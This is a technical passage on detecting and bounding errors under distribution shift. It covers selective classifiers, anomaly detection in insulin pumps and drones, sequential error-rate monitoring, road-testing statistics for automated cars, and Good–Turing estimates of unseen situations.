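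Covariate shift can hold even when λ is large. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 1,000, all labeled 1, and the test inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all labeled 0. Covariate shift holds because each number's correct label stays the same. If the class contains only threshold rules, such as "1 above 300", these rules can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, so the discrepancy is at most 0.002. But λ is 0.998 because no threshold separates even numbers from odd ones. A classifier that always outputs 1 makes no errors on the training inputs but mislabels every test input.

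If the designer adds the rule "1 if the number is even" to the class, λ falls to zero and the discrepancy rises to 1. The designer can now detect the danger by measuring the discrepancy on unlabelled data, whereas before it was hidden in λ, which nobody can measure. A richer class can help in this way, but it also has a higher VC dimension, so the learner needs more data and a selector will usually reject more inputs.

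Reweighting, a popular alternative, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Ben David, Lu and colleagues found pairs of tasks in which the learner receives the same data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting can increase λ by any amount without the operator noticing.

### Enough data but not enough time

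The number of examples a learner needs is a statistical limit. There can also be a computational limit, when the data are enough to determine a good selector but no known algorithm finds it in reasonable time.

In step 2, Rejectron can find the rule with the highest score by solving an artificial learning problem. In this problem, each training input appears Λ times with the label that h gives it, and each accepted test input appears once with the opposite label. In the first round of the blood-test example, with Λ = 9, the problem has 72 entries labeled healthy and 20 labeled diseased. The interval from 3 to 4 makes the fewest errors, 11.

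This search is easy with one feature but can be extremely hard with many, even for halfspaces, which are rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. A halfspace that fits the data perfectly is easy to find if one exists. Usually none fits the artificial data perfectly, and minimizing the number of errors is then NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm works in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

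Klivans and colleagues avoid this search by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs with d features, their TDS learner takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)). Even under this assumption, any TDS learner for convex sets on Gaussian inputs needs time of about 2^d, whereas ordinary learners can learn them in about 2^(√d). With 100 features, and ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰ steps compared with a thousand.

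A PQ learner, which selects individual inputs to reject, can be turned into a TDS learner, which accepts or rejects a whole test set. The TDS learner accepts the test set if the PQ learner's selector rejects few of its inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that when P can be any distribution, an efficient TDS learner can also be turned into an efficient PQ learner, even though the TDS learner's task seems easier.

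If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses its classifier everywhere. If it rejects, the rejection gives information about how the two distributions differ. Suppose the TDS learner uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 95% of the time when they all come from P, but 5% when they all come from Q. Replacing the P inputs with Q inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 90 percentage points over 1,000 steps, so at least one step lowers it by 0.09 points or more. Placing a new input in that position gives a very weak test of whether the input came from P or Q.

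The PQ learner combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions. It rejects regions that contain almost only test data. In regions that contain almost only training data, it can give any label, since few test inputs fall there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and its classifiers have low error.

Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which are rules such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and no vaccination)". Researchers have looked for an efficient way to learn DNF formulas for decades and widely believe that none exists. The result above extends this difficulty to TDS learning of halfspaces, even when no input lies close to the boundary. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces therefore needs an assumption about the training distribution or some other source of information.

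Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that membership queries are one such source. Before seeing the test set, the learner may choose inputs and ask for their correct labels. For a halfspace through the origin, the correct label of x is the sign of w·x, where both vectors have length 1. Suppose queries give the learner an estimate ŵ within 0.01 of w. Then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most 0.01, so whenever ŵ·x is at least 0.02 from zero, its sign is the correct label. The learner accepts those inputs and rejects the ones nearer the boundary, whatever the test distribution. If too many training inputs are near the boundary, it transforms the data to spread them out and repeats the procedure on those still unlabelled.

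Someone has to answer the queries, though, and an algorithm may choose inputs that make no sense to a person, such as a blend of two photographs. The answers also give the correct labels as they were before deployment, so they can't reveal a later concept shift.

### Filtering with the classifier's own predictions

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to known training distributions and gives much faster PQ learners for several classes. The method first trains a classifier, then removes test inputs that are inconsistent with it by comparing Chow parameters, which are moments weighted by the classifier's predictions.

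In each pass, the method searches for a polynomial that is much larger on test inputs predicted as 1 than on training inputs predicted as 1. It rejects any input predicted as 1 where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, then searches again. It treats inputs predicted as 0 the same way. Each pass removes a much larger share of the test data than of the training data, so the total false alarm rate stays low.

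The method requires only that the weighted moments on test inputs are no more than a fixed multiple of those on training inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and test inputs from 0 to 1. A classifier that predicts 1 for positive numbers does so for half the training inputs and all the test inputs. A selector with few false alarms still has to accept nearly all of these test inputs, so the method can't require the moments to match exactly. In this example, a multiple of 2 is enough.

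The running times below are for constant error and false alarm rates, under covariate shift:

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Best earlier time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a polynomial of degree 2 | Uniform, d features of ±1 | 2^(O(d)) | polynomial in d |
| Sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree | Gaussian | 2^(poly(d)) | polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform, d features of ±1 | d^(Õ(√s)) | d^(O(log² s)) |

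The improvement for DNF formulas matters mainly in theory. If we set constants to 1, use base-2 logarithms and ignore other logarithmic factors, both exponents equal 256 at a formula size of 65,536, and the new exponent is smaller only for larger formulas.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also allow for imperfect rules. They split λ into the training error and the test error of the best joint rule, λ_train and λ_test. If the selector may reject a share η of training inputs, the error on accepted test inputs is at most

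λ_test + (λ_train + best training error) / η + ε.

In the example with the flipped region, λ_train and the best training error are zero and λ_test is 0.1, so the bound again permits an error of 10%. If all three quantities are 1%, the bound permits an error of 41% when η is 5% and 11% when η is 20%, not counting ε. A low error rate on training inputs can become much higher on test inputs because a region with 1% of the training inputs may hold a third of the test inputs.

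### Removing a term from the bound

The standard TDS guarantee for imperfect rules is loose even without distribution shift. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 5% of inputs, λ includes that error twice and equals 10%. The guarantee adds the best training error to λ, giving an error bound of 15%, although an ordinary learner can get close to 5%.

Stavropoulos proposes judging a classifier h by its shift multiaccuracy error:

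max over f of (share of test inputs on which h and f disagree − training error of f).

When this quantity is close to zero, h disagrees with each rule on the test inputs at most about as often as that rule was wrong in training. An operator can estimate the quantity without test labels. The test error of h is at most this quantity plus λ, which can't be measured. In the example, this improves the guarantee from 15% to about 10%. When there is no shift, a learner that meets the new standard can be converted efficiently into an ordinary one with error close to 5%.

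The new standard also clarifies the limits on sample size and running time. The number of examples needed depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely its rules can match random labels. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, Stavropoulos proves that the large family of algorithms that use only approximate averages of the data needs about d^(1/ε) time. The best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the exponents are 10 and 100.

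### How far this is from neural networks in use

The theorem for Rejectron applies to any class with a finite VC dimension, including neural networks of a fixed size, but it requires impractically many examples for large networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. If its VC dimension were also 25 million, an ε of 0.1 would require about 2.5 billion labelled examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. ImageNet has just over a million. Real networks generalize much better than their VC dimension suggests, but the theorem's bound does not reflect this.

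Another obstacle is that Rejectron's proof requires finding the rule with the highest score, and training a second network may not find it. If the search misses a network that fits the training data and disagrees with h on many test inputs, Rejectron can stop too early with a high error. The handwriting experiment used a random forest and a small neural network, with only one round of rejection. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees need a more sophisticated algorithm.

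The faster learners assume that training inputs follow a Gaussian, uniform or similarly simple distribution, which photographs do not. Even checking moments becomes impractical as their degree rises. For small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, there are about 4.7 million moments up to degree 2 and 3.7 trillion up to degree 4.

A designer could apply these methods to a trained network's features, which are fewer and may be better behaved. But the correct answer must then be a simple function of the features. The network that gave dogs the features of cats fails this requirement, because no rule based on those features can tell the two apart. If the training inputs are all cats and the test inputs are all dogs with matching features, every test of the features passes and λ is 1.

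## Machines whose dynamics change while their sensor readings look normal

Tests of the inputs cannot reveal that the correct answers have changed. Machines that move or regulate something can still detect such a change, because their sensors soon record the effects of their actions. For example, after an automated insulin pump gives a dose, the next glucose readings show whether the dose had its usual effect.

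Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, simulated a fault that had occurred in the Medtronic 670G insulin pump. A problem with the insulin cartridge held back insulin but left no trace in the pump's log. The patient notices only high glucose and may request more insulin, sometimes by reporting a meal they did not eat. The delayed and extra insulin can then act together and cause dangerously low glucose.

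The researchers fitted a standard model of glucose and insulin to the simulated readings and checked its seven coefficients. Their score was roughly the largest relative change in any coefficient. The score's normal range was −0.02 to 0.04, and in nine simulated faults it was between 0.27 and 0.53. They report that glucose stayed above the safety limit of 70 mg/dl in all nine, so checking that limit would have missed them.

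The study is very small. It set the normal range with six cases, and a seventh normal case has a one-in-seven chance of scoring higher than all of them. Six cases therefore can't guarantee the 95% coverage the researchers wanted. Without further assumptions, that guarantee requires at least 19 cases.

### The same readings in a different order

Banerjee and Gupta extended this work to other machines in *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*. Their formal definition and the scores reported below come from an unofficial online summary of the paper. They define an unknown unknown as a change in the coefficients of the equations that govern the machine, while the readings keep roughly their usual distribution, whereas an ordinary anomaly changes the distribution but not the coefficients.

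A simple example is a drone that records its tilt ten times a second. Normally it corrects a tilt gradually, so each reading is

next tilt = 0.8 × current tilt + 0.6 × gust,

where the gusts are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a fault the drone overcorrects, and 0.8 becomes −0.8. The tilt has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree in both cases, so a detector that judges readings one at a time does no better than chance.

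A detector that uses the normal equation to predict each reading from the one before does much better. Its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees before the fault and 1.71 degrees after it. If it flags errors larger than 1.18 degrees in either direction, it has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 49% on a single prediction.

If the current tilt is the input and the next tilt is the label, this is a pure concept shift. It is detectable because the label arrives a tenth of a second later without anyone supplying it.

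The claim that such faults are not out-of-distribution is therefore true of single readings but not of sequences. In the drone example, the correlation between consecutive readings changes from 0.8 to −0.8. Banerjee and Gupta's detector uses only windows of readings, so by the two-world argument it could not detect a fault that left the distribution of whole windows unchanged. The summary's claim that purely data-driven methods cannot detect such faults is too strong, because a network that had learned the normal correlation could also detect the drone's fault.

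But prediction errors reveal the change only if the prediction involves the relation that changes. A model that always predicts zero tilt has errors equal to the tilt readings, whose distribution stays the same. Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2026), in *Surprised by Attention*, describe a similar problem in cars, where a steering command can look normal but no longer match the sideways acceleration that follows. They warn that detectors based on prediction errors can miss this mismatch.

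A change in dynamics is also not necessarily a fault. A drone that picks up a parcel, for example, would move differently. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which compares a robot's next state with a prediction, counts any change in dynamics as an anomaly, including disturbance forces and unexpected contacts.

### Eight benchmarks and a method that recovers equations

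Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks with ordinary anomalies in both the training and test data, but unknown unknowns only in the test data. Six use simulations, two each of drones, aircraft and insulin pumps. The other two use recordings, one of blocked tubes in Medtronic pumps and one of brain activity during epileptic seizures. Because doctors already know about seizures, the seizure benchmark tests whether a detector can find a change it was not trained on, but not whether it can find one nobody had anticipated.

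Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests showed no significant difference between readings from normal operation and those from the unknown unknowns. This suggests that a detector would get little information from individual readings, though it doesn't prove that the distributions are identical.

The proposed detector, SPIE-AD, assumes that equations with only a few terms describe the machine. For three variables and powers up to two, there are ten candidate terms, such as x, y² and xz. A regression first picks a few terms and estimates their coefficients. A neural network then adjusts the coefficients, within set limits, until the equations closely reproduce the readings.

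SPIE-AD does this for many windows of normal readings and stores the resulting coefficients. To score a new window, it multiplies the window's coefficients by the corresponding ones from each stored window, adds up the products, and averages these sums. Held-out normal windows determine the normal range of the score, so the designer needs no examples of faults.

The summary gives F1 scores for six of the eight benchmarks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and power, so it is high only if both are high.

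| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, F8Stuck (simulated) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Drone, UAVSimG (simulated) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Drone, UAVEMA (simulated) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Insulin cartridge fault (simulated) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked insulin tubes (recorded) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures (recorded) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

SPIE-AD scores best on simulated data, which suit a method that looks for equations because equations generated the data. On the recordings it scores about 70. If its precision and power were equal, it would miss about three in ten faulty steps, and about three in ten of its alarms would be false. The method may fail altogether on systems that no short equation describes.

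Its score also has the kind of blind spot described earlier for other scores. If the normal coefficients are all close to (3, 4), a normal window scores about 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A fault that changes the coefficients to (7, 1) also scores 3 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 25.

Even a perfect score would depend on what the machine is doing. For example, a car on a straight road produces almost no evidence about whether its steering works.

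### How a random detector can score 85%

Banerjee and Gupta argue that two common evaluation practices made existing detectors look better than they were. One is point adjustment, which applies to faults that last many time steps. If a detector flags any step of such a fault, the evaluation counts every step as detected.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps and contains ten faults of 100 steps each. A detector that flags 2% of steps at random will flag about 20 of the 1,000 faulty steps and 180 of the 9,000 normal ones, for an F1 of 3%. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one step in each fault, and point adjustment then credits it with every step in that fault. This gives it about 867 correctly flagged steps on average, with the same 180 false alarms, and raises its F1 to 85%.

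Point adjustment gives an alarm on the last step of a fault the same credit as one on the first. This has some justification, since an operator may need only one alarm per fault, but for an insulin pump an alarm on the last step could be too late. According to the summary, Anomaly Transformer, a well-known neural detector, got its high score on one aircraft benchmark from such late alarms.

The other practice is to choose the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels. In the same example, flagging 0.5% of steps at random gives an adjusted F1 of 55%, and flagging 2.5% gives 86%. A researcher with the test labels can pick the threshold that flags 2.5%.

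To demonstrate the problem, Banerjee and Gupta wrote a deliberately crude detector that compares the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each test window with those of one training window. The detector learns nothing, and they chose its settings by searching on the test set. With both practices in place, it matched or beat the trained detectors.

Nearly all the existing detectors had precision and power close to zero when there were no labelled anomalies to set their thresholds. This could mean that the scores contain no useful information, or only that the thresholds were wrong. AUROC, which needs no threshold, would help distinguish the two.

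### Monitoring the error rate

Operators can monitor mistakes directly in any system whose correct answers eventually arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore harmless shifts and respond only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method computes an upper limit U on the old error rate from held-out training cases, and a lower limit Lₜ on the current rate from the first t labelled cases in use. It raises an alarm when

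Lₜ > U + tolerance.

They tried this on a network trained on clean handwritten digits and then given distorted ones. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points. To a person, it is arguably the mildest distortion they tried. All the distortions were absent from the training data, so a detector of new inputs could reasonably have flagged every one.

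The lower limit has to stay valid however often the operator checks it. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every week on new cases, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but it would greatly reduce the test's power.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use limits that hold at all times at once, some of which come from bets like those in the conformal test martingale. Suppose the old error rate plus the tolerance is 10%. The gambler multiplies her capital by 1.5 after each mistake and by 0.944 after each correct prediction, which is a fair bet at an error rate of 10%. An alarm that sounds when her capital reaches 20 therefore again has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. She typically reaches 20 after about 245 labelled cases if the error rate is 15%, and after about 37 if it is 30%. *Sequential change detection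 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate has risen more.

Knowing in advance what a change will look like also shortens detection delay. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an average delay of 8.2 time steps when the designer knows the distribution after the change, and 12.4 when the designer doesn't. The false alarm rate stayed stable because it depends on the model of normal conditions.

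When conditions keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee applies to the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 15%, this average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 10%. An operator can detect the jump faster by starting a new test at every step, but then the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one.

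### How many labels it takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple sample size for an operator who checks only once. In n independent cases, the chance that the observed error rate exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.05, this falls to 5% when n is ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600. An operator who knows the old error rate can therefore label 600 cases and raise an alarm if the observed error rate is at least five percentage points higher. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

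This calculation limits only false alarms. If the true rate has risen by exactly five points, the observed rise will reach five points only about half the time. To catch such a rise 95% of the time while keeping the same limit on false alarms, the operator has to lower the threshold to 2.5 points and label about 2,400 cases. Catching a one-point rise takes 25 times as many, or about 60,000.

These numbers are pessimistic when mistakes are rare, because the inequality covers every possible error rate. For a rise from 5% to 10%, about 290 cases are enough for both purposes. But the operator may not know the old error rate precisely. With 1,000 held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas reduced this margin to about 2.5 points in simulations by using bounds that account for how much the losses vary.

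### Late, expensive and unrepresentative labels

Late labels delay the alarm and can also be misleading if some outcomes arrive sooner than others. A borrower can default on a three-year loan in the second month, but usually takes three years to repay it. The first labels for new loans will therefore include too many defaults, and a monitor that treats those labels as typical could raise a false alarm.

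When labels are expensive, more mistakes happen before the alarm. If the operator can label only one prediction in a hundred, collecting the gambler's 245 labeled cases takes 24,500 predictions. At an error rate of 15%, about 3,700 of those are wrong.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the delay by having a second model label the inputs that lack true labels. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with these artificial labels on 12% of inputs. On a small sample with true labels, its error rate is 15% when measured against the true labels and 10% when measured against the artificial ones. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. This correction removes the second model's bias however bad that model is, but a better model makes the estimate more precise.

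In the tests, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the limit on false alarms was a generous 25%. On distorted photographs, the alarm came about 160 steps after the error rate exceeded the tolerated level, compared with 200 using true labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the delay was 220 steps, compared with 250 using true labels alone. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the photograph experiment.

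The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. Suppose inspectors check only the 10% of predictions in which a classifier is least confident, and 30% of these are wrong. If the error rate among the other 90% rises from 1% to 11%, the overall rate rises from 3.9% to 12.9%. The inspectors would still find an error rate of 30%, however many low-confidence predictions they checked.

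Even with prompt, free and representative labels, an error-rate monitor can detect a rise in errors only after mistakes have occurred. At an error rate of 15%, the gambler's 245 cases include about 37 mistakes. That may be acceptable for a system that sorts photographs, where a mistake does little damage and the next prediction follows immediately. If the chance of a fatal accident doubled from one to two per million trips, the same kind of bet would typically need about 8 million trips, including about 16 fatal accidents, to detect the change.

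Monitoring a machine's dynamics can give an earlier warning because most of the errors it counts are harmless differences between predicted and actual readings. An insulin pump could record many of these errors before the patient came to harm, if the fault affected ordinary readings first.

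## Estimating the risk from situations never yet seen

Makers of automated cars cannot wait for fatal accidents to reveal a danger, so they try to estimate the risk before release, including the risk from situations nobody has tested or thought of. The main standard for this is ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), which applies to functions that use complex sensors and software to perceive their surroundings, from emergency braking to full self-driving.

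The standard deals with cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a car ahead. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings in a working system the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. This gives four classes, illustrated here with invented examples alongside ISO's road sign:

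| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | It brakes for a stopped car | It brakes for a certain road sign |
| Unknown to the developers | It slows down for a carnival float | It mistakes a reflection in a polished tanker for an oncoming car |

A scenario's class depends on the car as well as the road. A software update could make the tanker harmless or the float dangerous.

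Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design. For the unknown ones, they must show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard and lists exploration of real roads and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. The standard also requires monitoring after release, partly to check whether the earlier risk estimate was right.

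Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and no way to measure whether a set of test scenarios is complete. They reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements.

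The 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is still current. ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition in July 2026.

### Miles without a failure

One way to limit the risk from all scenarios at once, including unknown ones, is to drive a long way without a failure. If each of n independent trips has a probability p of failure, the chance that none of them fails is

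(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This chance is 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n trips without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 such trips, the limit is about 0.03%.

An example in the standard uses the same calculation for emergency braking. Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so the system may do it no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's drivers travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. The test cars must then drive about 6 million kilometres without once braking for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues note that if the cars fail, the developers may not simply extend the test, because that would raise the chance of an unsafe system passing by luck.

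Deaths are much rarer than rear-end collisions, so the required distance is much longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Matching it with 95% confidence takes

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This mileage is a historical figure, because it comes from the American death rate in 2013. If the human rate were 1.3, the distance would be 230 million miles.

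Cars that are safer than human drivers also often fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A tester who decides in advance to allow one death needs 435 million miles, but a car ten times as safe has a 92% chance of passing.

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing the test distance and found that all had shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests. One approach takes into account that not every hazardous action causes harm. If only one unnecessary braking in ten would lead to a collision, developers can tolerate ten times as many, and the test distance falls from 6 million kilometres to 600,000. But this relies on the one-in-ten figure being right in situations that nobody has tested.

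Another approach is to count a more common event that precedes the failure. For example, an emergency braking system may often falsely predict a collision without braking. If at most one false prediction in 20 leads to braking, the limit on false predictions can be 20 times as high as the limit on unnecessary braking, so testers can check it sooner. They have to estimate both the rate of false predictions and the fraction that lead to braking. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence. The method misses failures that occur without the expected precursor, a serious gap if the aim is to cover unknown scenarios.

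A draft technical specification suggested that cars that let the driver look away until prompted to take over need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's own calculation would require an infeasible test distance at higher levels of automation. The suggested amount of driving therefore can't establish the car's safety without other evidence.

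*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers can divide the overall criterion into targets for separate classes of scenario, then test each class in simulation, on a track or on the road. This makes it practical to concentrate on rare but known dangers. But an unlisted class gets no target, so developers still need evidence about what the list leaves out.

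### How often something new will turn up

A long record without failures doesn't show how many kinds of situation the cars have yet to meet. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on the general version of this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. They wanted to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all types that have not appeared in a sample.

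The obvious way to estimate probabilities is to give each type its share of past cases. But as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, this leaves no probability for anything new. The Good–Turing estimate instead uses the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are f₁ of them among n cases, then

estimated missing mass = f₁ / n.

If a log contains 10,000 cases and 40 types that appear only once, the chance that the next case will be of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

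This works because each logged case can be compared with the other 9,999 as if it were the next one to arrive. Of the 10,000 cases, 40 are the only ones of their type, so 0.4% would have been new to a log of all the others. The next case is compared with just one more case than that, so we can estimate its chance of being new at about 0.4% too.

The only difference is that the next case faces a log of 10,000 cases instead of 9,999. If type i has probability pᵢ, the averages over many possible logs are

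missing mass: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

estimate: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. For this log, that is 0.01 percentage points.

Chance matters more than this bias. If 20 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation for the typical error is

√(f₁ + 2f₂) / n = √80 / 10,000 ≈ 0.09 percentage points,

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. The missing mass is then probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

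A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error over n cases is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 10,000 cases, that means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. That worst case involves far more rare types than this log contains.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a proof that the probability of the missing mass exceeding its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). Replacing one case in a log changes f₁ by at most 2, which gives a similar bound on the probability that f₁ is far from its average. Together, the two bounds imply with 95% confidence that the missing mass is at most 5.0%, over 12 times the estimate. The margin between this limit and the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.1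 percentage points would take more than 20 million cases.

The same reasoning applies to types that have been seen only rarely. The total probability of types seen exactly k times is about (k + 1)fₖ₊₁ / n. With 20 types seen twice, the types seen once make up about 2 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.4%, of future cases. Together, unseen types and types seen once make up about 0.8% of future cases. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine learning. It estimates how often a deployed system will meet conditions with fewer past examples than a chosen minimum, and relates this to the system's accuracy and to when it should abstain.

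### How dangerous the new cases are

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all unseen types, called the missing mass, but it does not identify them, so it cannot distinguish a carnival float from a dangerous reflection. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that results about the missing mass cover only this total, and that estimating the probability of one particular unseen type is a separate problem.

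Suppose each of the 10,000 cases is an hour of driving, so the car meets something new about once in 250 hours. At 30 miles per hour, RAND's death rate for human drivers is about one per 3 million hours. If one new situation in 1,000 is fatal, new situations alone cause four deaths per million hours, or 12 times the human rate. If one in 100,000 is fatal, they cause deaths at about an eighth of the human rate, and the log is equally compatible with either fraction.

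The missing mass is still an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new and hazardous type. *NOVA* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that search for new knowledge, where the unseen mass includes invalid results as well as valid ones. For driving, the missing mass is too high a limit to be much use. If the 10,000 hours passed without any failure, the rule of three limits failures of every kind to 0.03% of hours. Even then, about one new situation in 13 could end in failure.

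The estimate also depends on how the developers define a type. If every drive counts as "driving", no type appears only once in the log, so the estimate is zero. If they record enough detail, no two cases are alike, so the estimate is 100%. Birkemeyer and colleagues use a common scheme that describes scenarios at five levels: the road, its equipment, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the weather. Only ten options at each level would give 100,000 possible types, ten times the number of cases in the log.

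No level of detail is neutral for defining a situation. A useful definition would group situations that the car handles in the same way, but developers don't know how it handles situations they haven't tested. If the log records only "lorry", they will count the polished tanker among thousands of ordinary lorries and treat it as familiar in the estimate, although it is an unknown unknown.

Both Good–Turing and the rule of three assume that cases are independent and that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Developers can't use a log from Phoenix to estimate how many new situations a car will meet in Oslo. Dependence within the log also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. If a test car follows a lorry carrying a boat for 20 minutes and the log has an entry for each minute, this rare sight appears 20 times and isn't counted in f₁. The developers should count it as one encounter.

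Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that an automated driving system can also change the distribution of situations it encounters. For example, a version that brakes more cautiously than its predecessor may have more cars following too closely, so miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Developers can also look for unknown failures deliberately, as Attenberg and colleagues did with their contest to fool a hate-speech classifier. The share of submitted pages that exposed an error doesn't estimate the classifier's error rate, because people chose the pages to mislead it. For the same reason, developers can't use the results of such a search in the Good–Turing formula, which needs a representative sample.

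Lakkaraju and colleagues automate the choice of which inputs to check. Their method takes inputs that a classifier has confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat", and groups those with similar features and confidence. A multi-armed bandit algorithm then chooses which group to sample next, and a person checks a limited number of the inputs.

The algorithm favours groups in which it has found many errors, but adds a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled. In a basic version, a group's score is

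share of errors found + √(2 ln(total checks) / checks in this group).

After 30 checks, a group with six errors in ten checks scores 0.6 + 0.82 = 1.42. A group with no errors in two checks scores 0 + 1.84 = 1.84 and is checked next, because two checks are weak evidence that it contains no errors. The researchers' version also gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked inputs.

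They tested this on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, product reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. The person could check 20% of the confident predictions. In the training photographs, all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The classifier mistook white chihuahuas and brown dogs for cats, and the algorithm repeatedly sampled those groups and checked white cats less often.

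Across the four data sets, the full method did better than checking inputs at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the inputs furthest from the training data. It did so without using the training data, which the last of these methods had access to. Its advantage came partly from the grouping, which concentrated errors in fewer groups than a random division did.

Finding 100 misclassified white dogs is less informative than finding ten different kinds of mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested that later methods could give less reward for finding the same kind of mistake again. Bansal and Weld developed a related idea in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (2018). Their model scores a set of discovered errors by how well it covers the inputs the classifier is likely to receive.

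These algorithms choose from inputs that someone has already collected. Applied to recorded drives, they could find that a car misjudges polished tankers, but only if a camera had filmed one. People in a contest like Attenberg and colleagues' can bring in examples from elsewhere, though only ones they can find or imagine.

### Estimating which training examples are missing

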